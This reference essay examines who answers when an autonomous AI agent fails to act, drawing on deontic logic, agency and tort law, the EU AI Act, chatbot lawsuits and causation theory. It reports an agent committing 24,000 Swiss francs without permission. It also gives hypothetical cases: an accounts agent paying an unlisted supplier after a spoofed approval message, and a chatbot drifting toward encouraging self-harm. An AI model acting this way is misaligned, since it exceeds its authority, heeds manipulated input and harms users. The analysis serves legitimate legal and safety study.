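# Accountability for what an autonomous agent did not do, and what evidence of restraint can prove

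## When is not acting a failure, and when is it restraint?

An autonomous agent is AI-driven software that acts through tools, such as a payment system or an e-mail account, without a person approving each step. An omission is a failure to take an action that the agent, or a person responsible for it, had a duty to take. Restraint is declining to take a forbidden or harmful action that the agent had both the ability and the occasion to take. Somebody may have to answer for an omission, while restraint is a reason to trust the agent with more. Neither leaves an obvious trace, because in both cases the action did not happen.

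The provider is the organisation that develops the model or the agent. The operator deploys the agent and sets its permissions, and the user gives it day-to-day work. The model only produces text. A program called the harness runs the model, calls tools on its behalf and usually writes the log. When an agent makes a bank transfer, the harness executes it based on the model's output.

### An accounts agent

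For example, a company, as operator, might use an agent to handle its bills, with a bookkeeper as the user. The agent may pay invoices up to €10,000. It must not pay suppliers who are not on an approved list, and it must report duplicate invoices to a named employee within a day. In one month, it pays no unlisted supplier and reports no duplicate.

The missing payments look like obedience, but the missing reports could mean either a month with nothing to report or a breach. We can't be sure of either interpretation until we know why the agent didn't act, and there are at least five possible reasons. One involves a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them.

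| Why the action is missing | No payment to an unlisted supplier | No report of a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was unable | The payment tool has no way to enter a new payee | The agent has no e-mail tool |
| It had no occasion | No unlisted supplier sent an invoice | No duplicate arrived |
| It did not notice | The invoice sat in a folder that the agent never opened | The second copy carried a new number, and the agent took it for a new bill |
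| Something blocked it | The agent ordered the payment and a guardrail stopped it | The agent sent the report and the mail server rejected it |
| It declined | The agent checked the list, found no entry and held the invoice | The agent matched the two invoices and sent nothing |

In the payments column, only the last row is restraint. The reports column is harder to classify. An agent has left its task undone whether it overlooked a duplicate or noticed it and did not report it. If the agent has no e-mail tool, the failure looks more like that of the operator, who assigned the task without providing the means to do it. The deadline also matters, because if a duplicate arrived on the last afternoon of the month, not having reported it by midnight is not yet an omission.

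Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has an open question about what an agent must be able to do before it can have a duty. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) separates several possible conditions, including the opportunity to use an ability, control over the outcome and the power to refrain from complying. The traditional utilitarian version requires only that one of the agent's choices would guarantee what the duty prescribes. This allows vacuous duties, which the agent satisfies whatever it does. A stricter version requires that the agent be able to violate the duty deliberately. If the payment tool accepts only listed payees, the ban on unlisted suppliers is vacuous, and the agent's perfect compliance is no evidence about the agent.

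### Forbearing and refraining

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Act and Ability* (1963), drew the line between merely not doing something and forbearing to do it. An agent forbears an action when he "can do this thing but does in fact not do it". Someone in a room where the window is already shut does not shut it, but he does not forbear to shut it either, and nobody forbears to change the weather. The action has to be within the agent's ability, and the occasion has to allow it. (Von Wright uses "opportunity" for the occasion alone. Here the word covers more: a situation in which the agent had the ability, the access and the occasion.)

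The weakest sense of "forbear" does not require awareness, so an accounts agent with an unopened invoice in its folder forbears to pay it. Von Wright describes stronger senses in which the agent knows that it can act, knows this and decides not to, or decides not to despite temptation. Restraint requires something like this decision, but not temptation. Still, an agent that holds an invoice while the supplier threatens to stop deliveries has probably shown more restraint than one that holds it under no pressure.

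Forbearance is also neither praiseworthy nor blameworthy in itself. An agent that matches two invoices and sends nothing forbears to report, just as it forbears to pay when it holds a bill from an unlisted supplier. Under the operator's rules, not reporting is an omission and not paying is restraint.

Von Wright counts a failed attempt as forbearing if the act was within the agent's ability. This fits software badly. If an agent orders a payment and a guardrail blocks it, the agent has forborne to pay by his definition, but few people would call that restraint. He concedes that one could equally treat a failed attempt as a middle case between doing and forbearing.

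Von Wright describes a man on the bank of a river too wide for him to swim. Because he can't swim across, he cannot forbear to do so, but he can forbear to try, by staying on the bank. An agent is in the same position when a guardrail blocks payment to an unlisted supplier. It cannot make the payment, but it can still order it, so it can show restraint by not doing so. The comparison weakens if the agent has been told in its instructions that every such order will fail, because von Wright holds that nobody can try to do what he is convinced is impossible.

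Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff gave a more active account in 1988, which Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, restated. They start from the phrase "sees to it that", shortened to "stit", and write [a stit: Q] for "agent a sees to it that Q". Refraining from seeing to Q is then:

[a stit: not [a stit: Q]]

In words, the formula is "a sees to it that a does not see to it that Q". If Q is "the unlisted supplier has its money", the accounts agent refrains when its own choice guarantees that it is not the one who gets the supplier paid.

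Belnap pictures time as a tree that branches towards the future, and at some of the forks the agent chooses between groups of branches. For [a stit: Q] ("a sees to it that Q") to be true at a given instant, an earlier choice by the agent must have guaranteed that Q would be true at that instant, whatever else happened. When the agent made that choice, there must also have been an open branch on which Q would be false at that instant.

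One of his diagrams fits the accounts agent once the details are filled in. The agent starts work on its queue, and an invoice from an unlisted supplier may or may not arrive, by chance. If it does, the agent can order the payment or hold the invoice. Holding it is refraining, because that choice guarantees that the agent does not pay when it could have paid. If no such invoice arrives, the agent does not pay, but it does not refrain either. Its only choice was to start on the queue, which did not guarantee non-payment, because an invoice could still have arrived and the agent could have paid it.

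*A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) keeps the two accounts apart, on the ground that Belnap's refraining requires the agent to perform some other action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* notes that in some formal frameworks they are nevertheless provably equivalent. A set of teaching notes, Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, works through the result for "deliberative" stit, a variant that looks at the option the agent is taking now instead of an earlier choice:

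(not [a stit: Q] and possibly [a stit: Q]) if and only if [a stit: not [a stit: Q]]

Suppose the agent does not see to Q although it could. Whether it sees to Q depends only on the option it takes, so the option it took guarantees that it does not see to Q. Because it could have taken an option on which it did, it refrains in Belnap's sense, meaning that it sees to it that it does not see to Q. Conversely, an agent that refrains in this sense does not see to Q, and by the definition of stit there was an open alternative on which it did.

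So on both accounts, anyone who wants to show that an agent refrained from an action has to show that the agent could have taken it. A list of its actions will not contain that fact.

The accounts still differ when a third party intervenes. Suppose the agent holds the invoice and the bookkeeper then pays it by hand. For von Wright, the agent's opportunity to go on forbearing ends when the bookkeeper pays. In Belnap's diagram, the agent has refrained even on a branch where Q comes true by other means. The bookkeeper's payment on the bank statement therefore does not prove that the agent failed to refrain.

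### Whose omission, and can software decline?

When the report of a duplicate is missing, the failure may lie with the agent, with a person or with both. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) use "omission\*" for an AI system's failure to generate an output, and "omission" without the asterisk for one by an individual human or an institution.

Porter and colleagues use the example of a fictitious collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. The remote operator steering the crewless ship from shore loses his connection before he can change course. The ship's collision-avoidance system takes over, but its cameras are covered in salt, and it does not classify the other vessel in time or pass on the right instructions. Those are omissions\*. The poor upkeep of the cameras is a human or institutional omission. So is the missing control signal from shore,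 but they do not hold the operator morally responsible for it because he had no connection. They add that he might be responsible for not raising an alarm, if he could have raised one.

In the accounts office, the agent's silence about a duplicate is an omission\*, while the company's failure to give it a working address for the reports is an omission. In this framework an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, so the agent "must" report only in the sense that the operator set it that task. Liability has to trace back to people and institutions, whose legal duties to act are a separate matter. The definition of an omission\* is a little too narrow for agents, because an agent that closes the month with "no exceptions found" has generated an output but still hasn't reported the duplicate.

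Whether software can decline to do something is a harder question. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they "cannot choose not to act as they do". Taken literally, that would mean an AI agent can never show restraint. Belnap would probably have agreed, because his own sense of "action" was narrower than the one that covers programs and starter motors. But his formal notion of choice leaves open whether there is any intention behind a choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* allows that beings incapable of intentional action may still show genuine agency.

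A workable test is that an agent "declined" to send a payment order if it withheld the order because of the fact that made the payment forbidden. If the supplier had been on the approved list and nothing else had been different, the agent would have sent the order. An agent that never opened the folder fails this test because its output would be the same either way. An agent also fails if a guardrail stopped its order, because the agent itself withheld nothing. Applying the test doesn't require settling whether the agent has a will or a conscience.

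### Logs, hashes and signatures

Most evidence about an agent's conduct comes from records. A log is a list of entries that a program writes as events occur. Each entry records which tool the harness called, the inputs, what came back, and usually the time. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. Someone who kept last month's hash of a log can check whether this month's copy has changed. A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this data.

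These tools protect integrity, which means that nobody has changed the recorded entries since they were written. They do not by themselves ensure completeness, which means that every relevant event was recorded. They also do not make an entry true. If the harness signs the line "no duplicates this month" when there were three, the signature is still valid.

### Six claims about an action not taken

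"The agent did not pay any unlisted supplier" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. The arrangement below, from weakest to strongest, is this reference's own.

1. No harm was seen.
2. No record shows the action.
3. The action did not happen.
4. The agent had the opportunity.
5. The agent itself declined.
6. It would decline again in similar cases.

Each claim requires stronger evidence than the one before it but does not always imply it. For instance, a log could mistakenly show a payment that never took place, which would make claim 3 true and claim 2 false. Claims 4 and 5 assume claim 3 because they are about an action that did not happen.

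Suppose the month ends and nobody in the company has noticed a loss. The log may still contain a €400 payment to an unlisted supplier who happened to be honest and delivered the goods.

Suppose the log contains no such payment. The agent may still have paid the bill on the supplier's web page with the company card, using a browser tool whose clicks the harness does not log.

Bank and card statements could rule that out. If they cover every account the agent could reach and show no such payment, the action did not happen. But perhaps no unlisted supplier sent an invoice that month, or the payment tool would have rejected the payee. In either case the agent had no opportunity to make the payment, and the clean month is as much evidence about the incoming invoices and the payment tool as about the agent.

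Suppose an agent receives a €2,300 invoice from a supplier that is not on the approved list, and its payment tool would have accepted the payment. The agent mistakes the invoice for advertising and files it away. It could have paid and did not, but it never decided against paying. It would have filed the invoice the same way if the supplier had been on the list.

Crediting an agent with restraint requires showing that it declined to act, but blaming it for an omission does not. An agent can be charged with failing to report a duplicate if the duplicate existed, the agent could have reported it, and no report went out in time. Whether the agent declined to report the duplicate or overlooked it may affect how serious the failure is.

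Finally, suppose the agent does check the list and holds the invoice for that reason. The next month the same supplier attaches a message, apparently from the finance director, saying that approval is on its way, and the agent pays. It declined once but did not decline again in a similar case. Even an identical invoice could end differently on a second run, because models usually generate output partly at random. Von Wright makes a parallel distinction about ability. A person who opens a complicated lock once, by luck, could do it on that occasion, but knowing how to open it means succeeding on most occasions.

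Showing that the agent can decline does not help either, because Claim 6 is about how reliably it declines. The Ruhr University Bochum notes prove that an agent can see to something if and only if it can refrain from seeing to it, so any agent that can pay an unlisted supplier can also refrain from paying one.

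## Who answers for an agent that failed to act?

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States rarely hold anyone liable for harm that he merely failed to prevent. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown in a shallow pond owes no damages, even if he could have waded in without risk. If he had knocked the stranger in by running carelessly along the path, he would. (Some civil-law countries are stricter. Germany and France both make it a crime to withhold easy help from someone in danger.)

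Lord Hoffmann set out the usual reasons for not holding people liable when they fail to act in Stovin v Wise (1996), an English case about a council that had not cleared a bank of earth blocking the view at a dangerous junction. A duty to rescue intrudes on a person's freedom more than a duty to be careful in what he is already doing. The bystander can also ask why the law should pick on him when others could have helped. And people should normally pay for the harm their activities cause, but that is no reason to make someone who is doing nothing spend money on a stranger.

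These reasons apply poorly to an accounts agent, because the law does not protect the freedom of software and the operator picked this agent for this job. But courts ask whether some person or company had a duty to act, not what the agent owed. There are five main ways to acquire such a duty.

| Source of the duty | Ordinary example | Possible example in the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| Special relationship | A school must protect its pupils | An accountancy firm keeps the books for a client who relies on its judgement |
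| Undertaking a task | A neighbour promises to turn off the gas, so the owner does not go back | The provider says that the agent catches duplicates, so the company drops its own check |
| Creating a risk | A driver whose load falls onto the road must clear it or warn others | The provider ships an update that breaks the matching of invoices |
| Statute | A doctor must report certain infections | A law requires accountants to report suspected money laundering |
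| Contract | A security firm must answer an alarm | The provider's contract promises a report within a day |

### The unreported duplicate

Suppose a supplier sends the accounts agent the same €8,000 invoice twice. The agent pays the first copy and reports nothing about the second. The bookkeeper, who has heard nothing, pays the second copy by hand, and the supplier goes bankrupt before the company can reclaim the money.

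If the agent had paid both copies itself, a court would probably treat its failure to notice as part of a careless payment, just as failing to brake is part of careless driving. Here the agent only failed to report the duplicate, so a claimant needs to find someone who had a duty to make sure it did or to report the duplicate themselves.

The company is both the operator and the victim, so its only possible claim is against the provider. It becomes a defendant if it is an accountancy firm and the €8,000 belonged to a client. The client would rely on the contract, or on the firm's having undertaken the work, because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss between strangers. The firm could not simply answer that its software kept quiet. It would have to show reasonable care, for instance that it had tested the agent on duplicates, given it a working address for reports and looked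 into months with no reports at all. (Whether more care would have saved the money is a question of causation, which has its own difficulties when nothing happened.)

The provider's liability depends mostly on what it promised. Product liability law can apply to a failure to act, as when a smoke alarm fails to sound in a fire, but it generally covers only injury and property damage. A payment to a bankrupt supplier is neither, so the company would have to rely on its contract, which may well cap what the provider owes.

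The company might also complain of a failure to warn if the provider knew that the agent misses duplicate invoices with new numbers and told nobody. Existing law can more easily cover the provider's failure to disclose this flaw than the agent's failure to flag the invoice. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) compares the provider's position to that of a prescription drug manufacturer. In American cases, an adequate warning to the prescribing doctor can discharge the manufacturer's duty to warn the patient. Similarly, a provider that gives professionals adequate information about a system's uncertainty, sources and scope leaves the checking to them. A clear warning to the finance department about new invoice numbers would shift much of the responsibility to the company.

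The bookkeeper owes her employer ordinary care. If the company told her the agent would catch duplicates, she was hardly careless to pay an invoice it had not flagged. If she recognised the invoice and assumed the agent had a reason not to flag it, she should have spoken up, because she already knew what the report would have contained.

Yao notes that a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. The law does not create a duty to act, so the claimant still has to show that the defendant should have done something.

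### What a human agent would have owed

A human agent in the same job would have owed the report even if nobody had written it into her instructions because, unlike the passer-by at the pond, she has taken on a job in which staying silent can be a wrong. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sets out her duties using the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American common law that courts often follow. She must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that she knows or should know, if they are material to her duties or if she knows that her principal (the person or company she acts for) would want them. She must disclose her own breaches, and in a dispute she has to show that she disclosed enough. When her instructions are unclear, she may have to ask for clarification. She must also act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances.

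Software falls outside these rules. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, incapable "at present" of being legal agents. Kolt points out that the comment cites only one article in support and that legal scholars are divided on the question.

If the agent is not a legal person, vicarious liability, one of the usual routes to compensation, becomes uncertain. Under this doctrine, also called respondeat superior, the law attributes an employee's wrong to the employer, so a customer harmed by an employee's careless silence can sue the employer. If software cannot owe a duty, its silence is not a wrong that the law can attribute to anyone else. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a founder who hires AI agents instead of staff and lets them work without oversight, and describes holding the founder vicariously liable as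 a challenge. The customer would do better to look for something the founder or the company had failed to do.

Poor supervision is one such failure. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for foreseeable harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. That rule would fit the case of the duplicate well, since a company that never tests the agent or questions its silence is supervising it badly.

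The phrase "knows or should know" is harder to apply to software. If the log shows that the agent matched the two invoices and sent nothing, it seems fair to say it knew. If the second copy had a new number, it is less clear what the agent should have known. Kolt considers what AI agents know to be an open scientific question. A court could avoid that question by asking what a competent bookkeeper would have noticed.

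### The incentive to look away

Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI agents, without claiming that it already binds software. A human agent may know more than her principal, exceed her authority, serve someone else's interests or hand the work to a subagent. AI agents raise the same problems, and reports can easily get lost when work is delegated. Suppose the accounts agent has a second agent match invoices. The second agent tells the first about the duplicate, but the first does nothing. Should the second agent also have told the human principal? Kolt raises that question about subagents but does not settle it.

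Kolt largely accepts the objection that agency law evolved to govern people, who respond to money and the threat of punishment. Bonuses and fines don't work straightforwardly on software, and AI agents often fail through incompetence where a human agent would fail through disloyalty. He also quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depends on control, operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. This is particularly bad for omissions, because an operator that never checks on its agent may never learn that there was anything to report.

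He responds by allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The provider could have improved invoice matching for all its customers, while the company was best placed to notice that its address for reports no longer worked. So the answer depends on why the report was missing, which seems right. The test is much less helpful for dividing €8,000 between two parties who could both have prevented the loss.

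Kolt also wants better visibility into what agents do, through identifiers, real-time surveillance and logs, and he considers using AI agents to monitor other agents. A second program that compared incoming invoices with outgoing reports could catch the missing report. But monitoring agents are subject to the same risks as the agents they monitor, and trusting them too much could make matters worse.

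### Duties for the agent itself

A more radical proposal is to give the agent legal duties of its own. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these duties should be about as broad as a human's, and that the law should require developers to design agents that rigorously satisfy them, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues say current models can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, so they think programmers no longer have to translate laws into code, as much of the earlier scholarship assumed they would.

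They admit that this would be a significant change. The law regulates even corporations through the people who act for them, and an animal cannot break the law at all. Still, they see corporate personhood as a precedent for admitting a new kind of actor. In a passage that *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes, they also argue that agency law historically assumed agents had their own obligation to follow the law, which helped stop principals from profiting at others' expense. A company that replaces its bookkeeper with software removes the person who had that obligation.

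For omissions, the proposal would supply the wrong that vicarious liability requires. But its central behaviour is refusal, which is not enough to fulfil a duty to act. An agent that does nothing whenever it is in doubt will break many reporting duties, even though it will break few prohibitions. The "broad set of legal requirements" that O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind could include reporting duties. If an accountancy firm's agent came across signs of money laundering, for instance, it would then have to make a report that its principal might not want. Law-following design would probably add little in the duplicate invoice case, where the duty comes from the operator's instructions and not from a statute.

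The objection I'd expect most lawyers to raise is that a duty means little if its bearer can't pay damages or fear prison.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) replies that because AI agents lack the human fear of imprisonment, lawsuits and disgrace, their design must constrain them as sanctions constrain people. The proposal also leaves the principal's liability in place. This is a fair reply, but somebody must still enforce the duty against the developer or the operator. The agent's own duty adds a standard by which a court could call its silence a breach.

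Workshop participants disagreed about whether liability alone would be enough. Some thought that rules adapted from employers' liability could give private companies adequate incentives. Others doubted that insurers, who would bear much of the cost, could price or reduce the risks, since insurance does not seem to have improved practices much in cybersecurity, a comparable field. Few disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

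Laws written for people may also not suit software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of actions that are harmless when humans take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems, and suggests that the law may need amending. With omissions, the problem can instead be that the law demands too much of an agent. The law tolerates a good deal of human silence because speaking up takes time and nobody can watch everything. An agent that reads the invoices of ten thousand companies could notice frauds that no bookkeeper would see. Requiring it to report them all would come close to the "perfect enforcement" that Lawfare lists among the risks of automated compliance.

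### Finding the step where things went wrong

Yao assigns no duties to the agent and asks how the human and the software were working together when the harm occurred. In pure tool use, the human controls every step, and ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. In collaborative planning, either the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the human acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the goal with one the user never endorsed, and the developer is liable without proof of fault (strict liability).

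To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the log of the interaction:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible or legally consequential act, without confirmation?

Yao discusses a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. The developer or deployer may be liable if the system had no spending cap and no confirmation step, and Heyneman might share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority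 to pay. Part of the complaint concerns an omission, the agent's failure to ask first.

The unreported duplicate is harder to classify because the log contains no harmful step. A court could look at the moment the agent closed the second invoice, or finished the day's work, without sending a report. But if the agent never opened that invoice, the log may contain no step to which the four questions apply.

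The same difficulty affects the "Reasonable Agent" standard that Yao proposes for developers. It requires confirmation before high-risk actions, disclosure of uncertainty and sources, periodic checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goals, and tamper-evident logs. A confirmation step does nothing about an action the agent never attempts. The periodic checks are more useful here, especially if they compare the tasks assigned with the tasks completed.

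Supporters of strict liability would skip most of this analysis. David Vladeck argued in 2014 that advanced AI undermines the assumptions behind the principal-agent relationship so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable rule. Yao replies that fault is still worth examining when a log lets a court reconstruct what happened, but concedes that strict liability serves victims better when such evidence is unavailable. Even strict liability needs some account of what the agent was supposed to do, because otherwise no one can tell whether its inaction was a defect.

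Another objection is that the party most likely to face a claim also controls the log. To address this, the framework lets courts hold missing or selective records against that party. This raises questions about the burden of proof that go beyond duties to act.

### Oversight and reporting under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates several duties to act, mostly for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers (the Act's word for operators) must assign competent people to this oversight and monitor the system in use. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also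 report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition of a serious incident covers malfunctions that lead to serious harm "directly or indirectly", which seems wide enough to include a system that should have raised an alarm and didn't.

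Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The postponement covers the oversight and deployer duties. Article 73 is in a separate chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before the same dates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

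An agent that only handles invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the duplicate would still fall under contract and negligence law. Even where the Act does apply, human oversight works better for harmful actions than for omissions. A stop button doesn't help when an agent fails to act, and an overseer can notice a missing report only if they know what the agent should have reported. Kolt cites a more general form of this problem, which is that the law requires humans to monitor systems designed to outperform them.

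### Lawsuits over chatbots that did not step in

The best-known lawsuits about an AI system's failure to intervene concern chatbots, which mostly talk rather than act through tools. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, with claims that included failure to warn. A federal court in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed on 21 May 2025. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, which would end the case without a ruling on what the company should have done.

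Yao's main example of autonomous drift is a scenario based on this litigation, in which the chatbot moves towards encouraging self-harm without instruction from the user. The example treats the harm as something the system did. The complaint about missing warnings and safeguards is about what the company did not do, and it could succeed even if no single message was clearly wrongful.

Raine v. OpenAI is closer to a pure omission. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued in San Francisco in August 2025. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

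If the allegation about the flags is right, it helps to establish that the system had detected the danger and that the company had an opportunity to respond, but not that the company had a duty to do so. California's Supreme Court held in Tarasoff v. Regents (1976) that a therapist may have to protect someone whom a patient threatens, but that duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A chatbot company's relationship with its users is different, although one could argue that by scanning messages for danger, the company undertook to act on what it found. California has since created a statutory duty for operators of companion chatbots, who from January 2026 must maintain a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services.

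### The Medicare portal

An organisation can also fail to act after an incident. In August 2026 OpenAI learned of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. The access was an act, but OpenAI's delay in telling the government may have been an omission. The delay lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

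This case avoids much of the difficulty of the accounts agent. OpenAI knew about the access and was able to tell the government, so it plainly had the opportunity. It is harder to say whether it had a legal duty to do so, and how quickly. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to notify, so it does not obviously cover a company that learns of access to somebody else's system. If OpenAI's own software was responsible for the access, the better argument for a duty would be that a party that creates a risk must warn those exposed to it.

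That argument sets no fixed deadline. Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not govern an Australian portal, but its 15-day limit is a rough comparison. OpenAI would have met such a limit if it learned of the access on or after 26 August, but would have been 25 days late if it learned on 1 August.

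## When does inaction count as a cause of harm?

Someone who breaches a duty to act usually owes compensation only if the breach caused the loss. Courts tend to start with the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct caused the loss if the loss would not have happened without it. The €8,000 duplicate looks like an easy case. If the accounts agent had reported the second copy, the bookkeeper would not have paid it, and the company would still have its money.

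But many other people could also have prevented the loss. The supplier's clerk could have pointed out the duplicate, and so could an auditor or a stranger who happened to see both invoices. When a loss results from an action, only a few people did anything that could have led to it, but nearly everyone in the world fails to prevent a loss that results from an omission.

*Causing and Nothingness* (Beebee, 2004) gives the example of Flora, who usually waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour. She stops, and the orchids die. Her failure to water them passes the but-for test, but so does the failure of people on another continent who have never heard of the orchids. By the same test, the absence of a hungry koala is a cause of a geranium's survival in London.

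### Counting only omissions that breach a norm

The usual fix adds a second condition. In the version Beebee formulates, an absence causes a result only if the result depends on it and the absence is either abnormal or a breach of some moral, legal, epistemic or other norm. Flora's failure to water is abnormal because she normally does it. A park ranger's failure to inspect a rotten tree also meets the condition, even on her first day, because inspecting trees is her legal duty. Sarah McGrath proposed a similar rule in 2005, under which an omission causes an event if the omitted action is a "normal would-be preventer" of it.

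Beebee thinks this captures how people talk but rejects it as an account of causation, because what causes what should not depend on human rules or on whose standards of foresight one adopts. In her view, absences cause nothing, although they can explain things. Saying that the orchids died because Flora didn't water them gives true information about how they came to die. This distinction may matter less for liability than it seems, because a court could ask whether the missing report explains the loss. It would still need a norm to pick that explanation out from all the others.

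She also tries a repair that doesn't rely on norms, in which an absence counts as a cause only if the missing event happens in a possible world reasonably close to ours. One problem is that this excuses consistent negligence. If a drug company hardly ever tests its products, a world in which it tests them is remote, so its failure to warn patients would count as having no effects. An agent that has never reported a duplicate would be excused in the same way.

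Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, build norms into a mathematical account of causation. They rank possible worlds by how normal they are, and a hypothetical change can show that something was a cause only if the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. If orchids die for lack of water, Flora's failure to water them can therefore count as a cause, but a stranger's failure to fly in and water them can't, because a world in which the stranger did so would be less normal than the actual one. "Normal" can refer to frequency, morality, law, an institution's policy or the proper functioning of a machine. They accept that this makes verdicts about causes partly subjective, but hold that what would happen under each possible change is objective.

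People do seem to judge this way. In *Cause by Omission and Norm*, Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) told participants about an invented ball game in which a player doesn't warn a teammate about an opponent, and the opponent knocks the teammate out. They kept the answers of 58 people. Half of these had read that the rules allowed players to talk, and 72% of that half said the silence caused the teammate's exit. Among those who had read that the rules forbade talking, 24% said so.

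In a second experiment, 65 people read about a machine that broke down because nobody had oiled it. Oiling it was Janet's job. When Kate was the backup, 92% said her omission caused the breakdown, compared with 21% when nobody expected her to oil it. About 95% said Janet's omission caused it in both versions, so naming a backup added a second cause without displacing the first. The samples are small and the characters are human, but a company that installs a second agent to catch what the first one misses should probably expect people to see both agents' omissions as causes when both miss something.

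*Absence and Abnormality* objects that some normal absences still seem to be causes, because they belong to a mechanism of double prevention, in which one thing stops another that would have stopped the effect. For example, approving an invoice might lift an automatic hold that would have blocked the payment. The absence of the hold violates no norm, yet it is part of how approval leads to payment. Norms are therefore better for identifying whom to blame than for describing how a system works.

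### When nobody wrote the duty down

The accounts agent has an explicit instruction to report duplicates. Many agents have a broader instruction, such as "deal with our supplier invoices". If such an agent misses a duplicate, which norm has it breached?

Frequency helps if the agent has reported duplicates for eleven months and then misses one. It doesn't help with an agent that started last week, and it gives the wrong answer for one that has never reported anything. Frequency also depends on whose behavior is counted. Halpern and Hitchcock mention an open debate about whether people judge by what is typical of the individual or of its population. With software, the population could be every customer's copy of the agent, or only the copies that received the latest update.

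Proper functioning is a better standard. A product sold for handling invoices should catch duplicates even if nobody wrote that down, but a general-purpose agent has no such narrow function. Suppose an agent booking travel searches the company mailbox for a flight receipt and finds two copies of the same invoice. A human assistant would probably mention it, but people will disagree about whether the agent should. A ranking of worlds can record that disagreement but can't settle it.

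Halpern and Hitchcock say that a choice of norms is open to rational criticism, and that a lawyer would have to argue for the norms she chose. This seems right, but it means that where nobody wrote down the agent's duties, a dispute about causation largely repeats the dispute about duty. The operator should not benefit from that vagueness, since its failure to tell the agent what to report may itself breach a norm.

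### Two silent agents

Suppose two agents see the same invoices, one to pay them and the other to match them, and neither reports a duplicate. Whether each agent's failure to report caused the loss depends on how many reports it would have taken to stop the payment.

A structural-equation model represents this with variables and with equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. Let T be true if a duplicate arrives, R1 and R2 if the first and second agent report it, and H if the company loses the money. If one report would have been enough, the equation is:

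H = T and not R1 and not R2

If the finance department stops a payment only when both agents object, it is:

H = T and not (R1 and R2)

In both cases a duplicate arrived, neither agent reported it, and the money was lost. Each agent's silence passes the but-for test under the first equation but not under the second, where a single report would not have prevented the loss.

It would be odd to conclude that neither silence caused the loss. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoid this by allowing the test to run under a contingency, meaning a hypothetical change to other variables. As Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, state the definition, it has three conditions:

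1. The candidate cause and the effect both actually occurred.
2. Under some contingency, changing the candidate cause removes the effect. The contingency must not remove the effect by itself, even if variables on the path between the two go back to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the effect depend on the candidate cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

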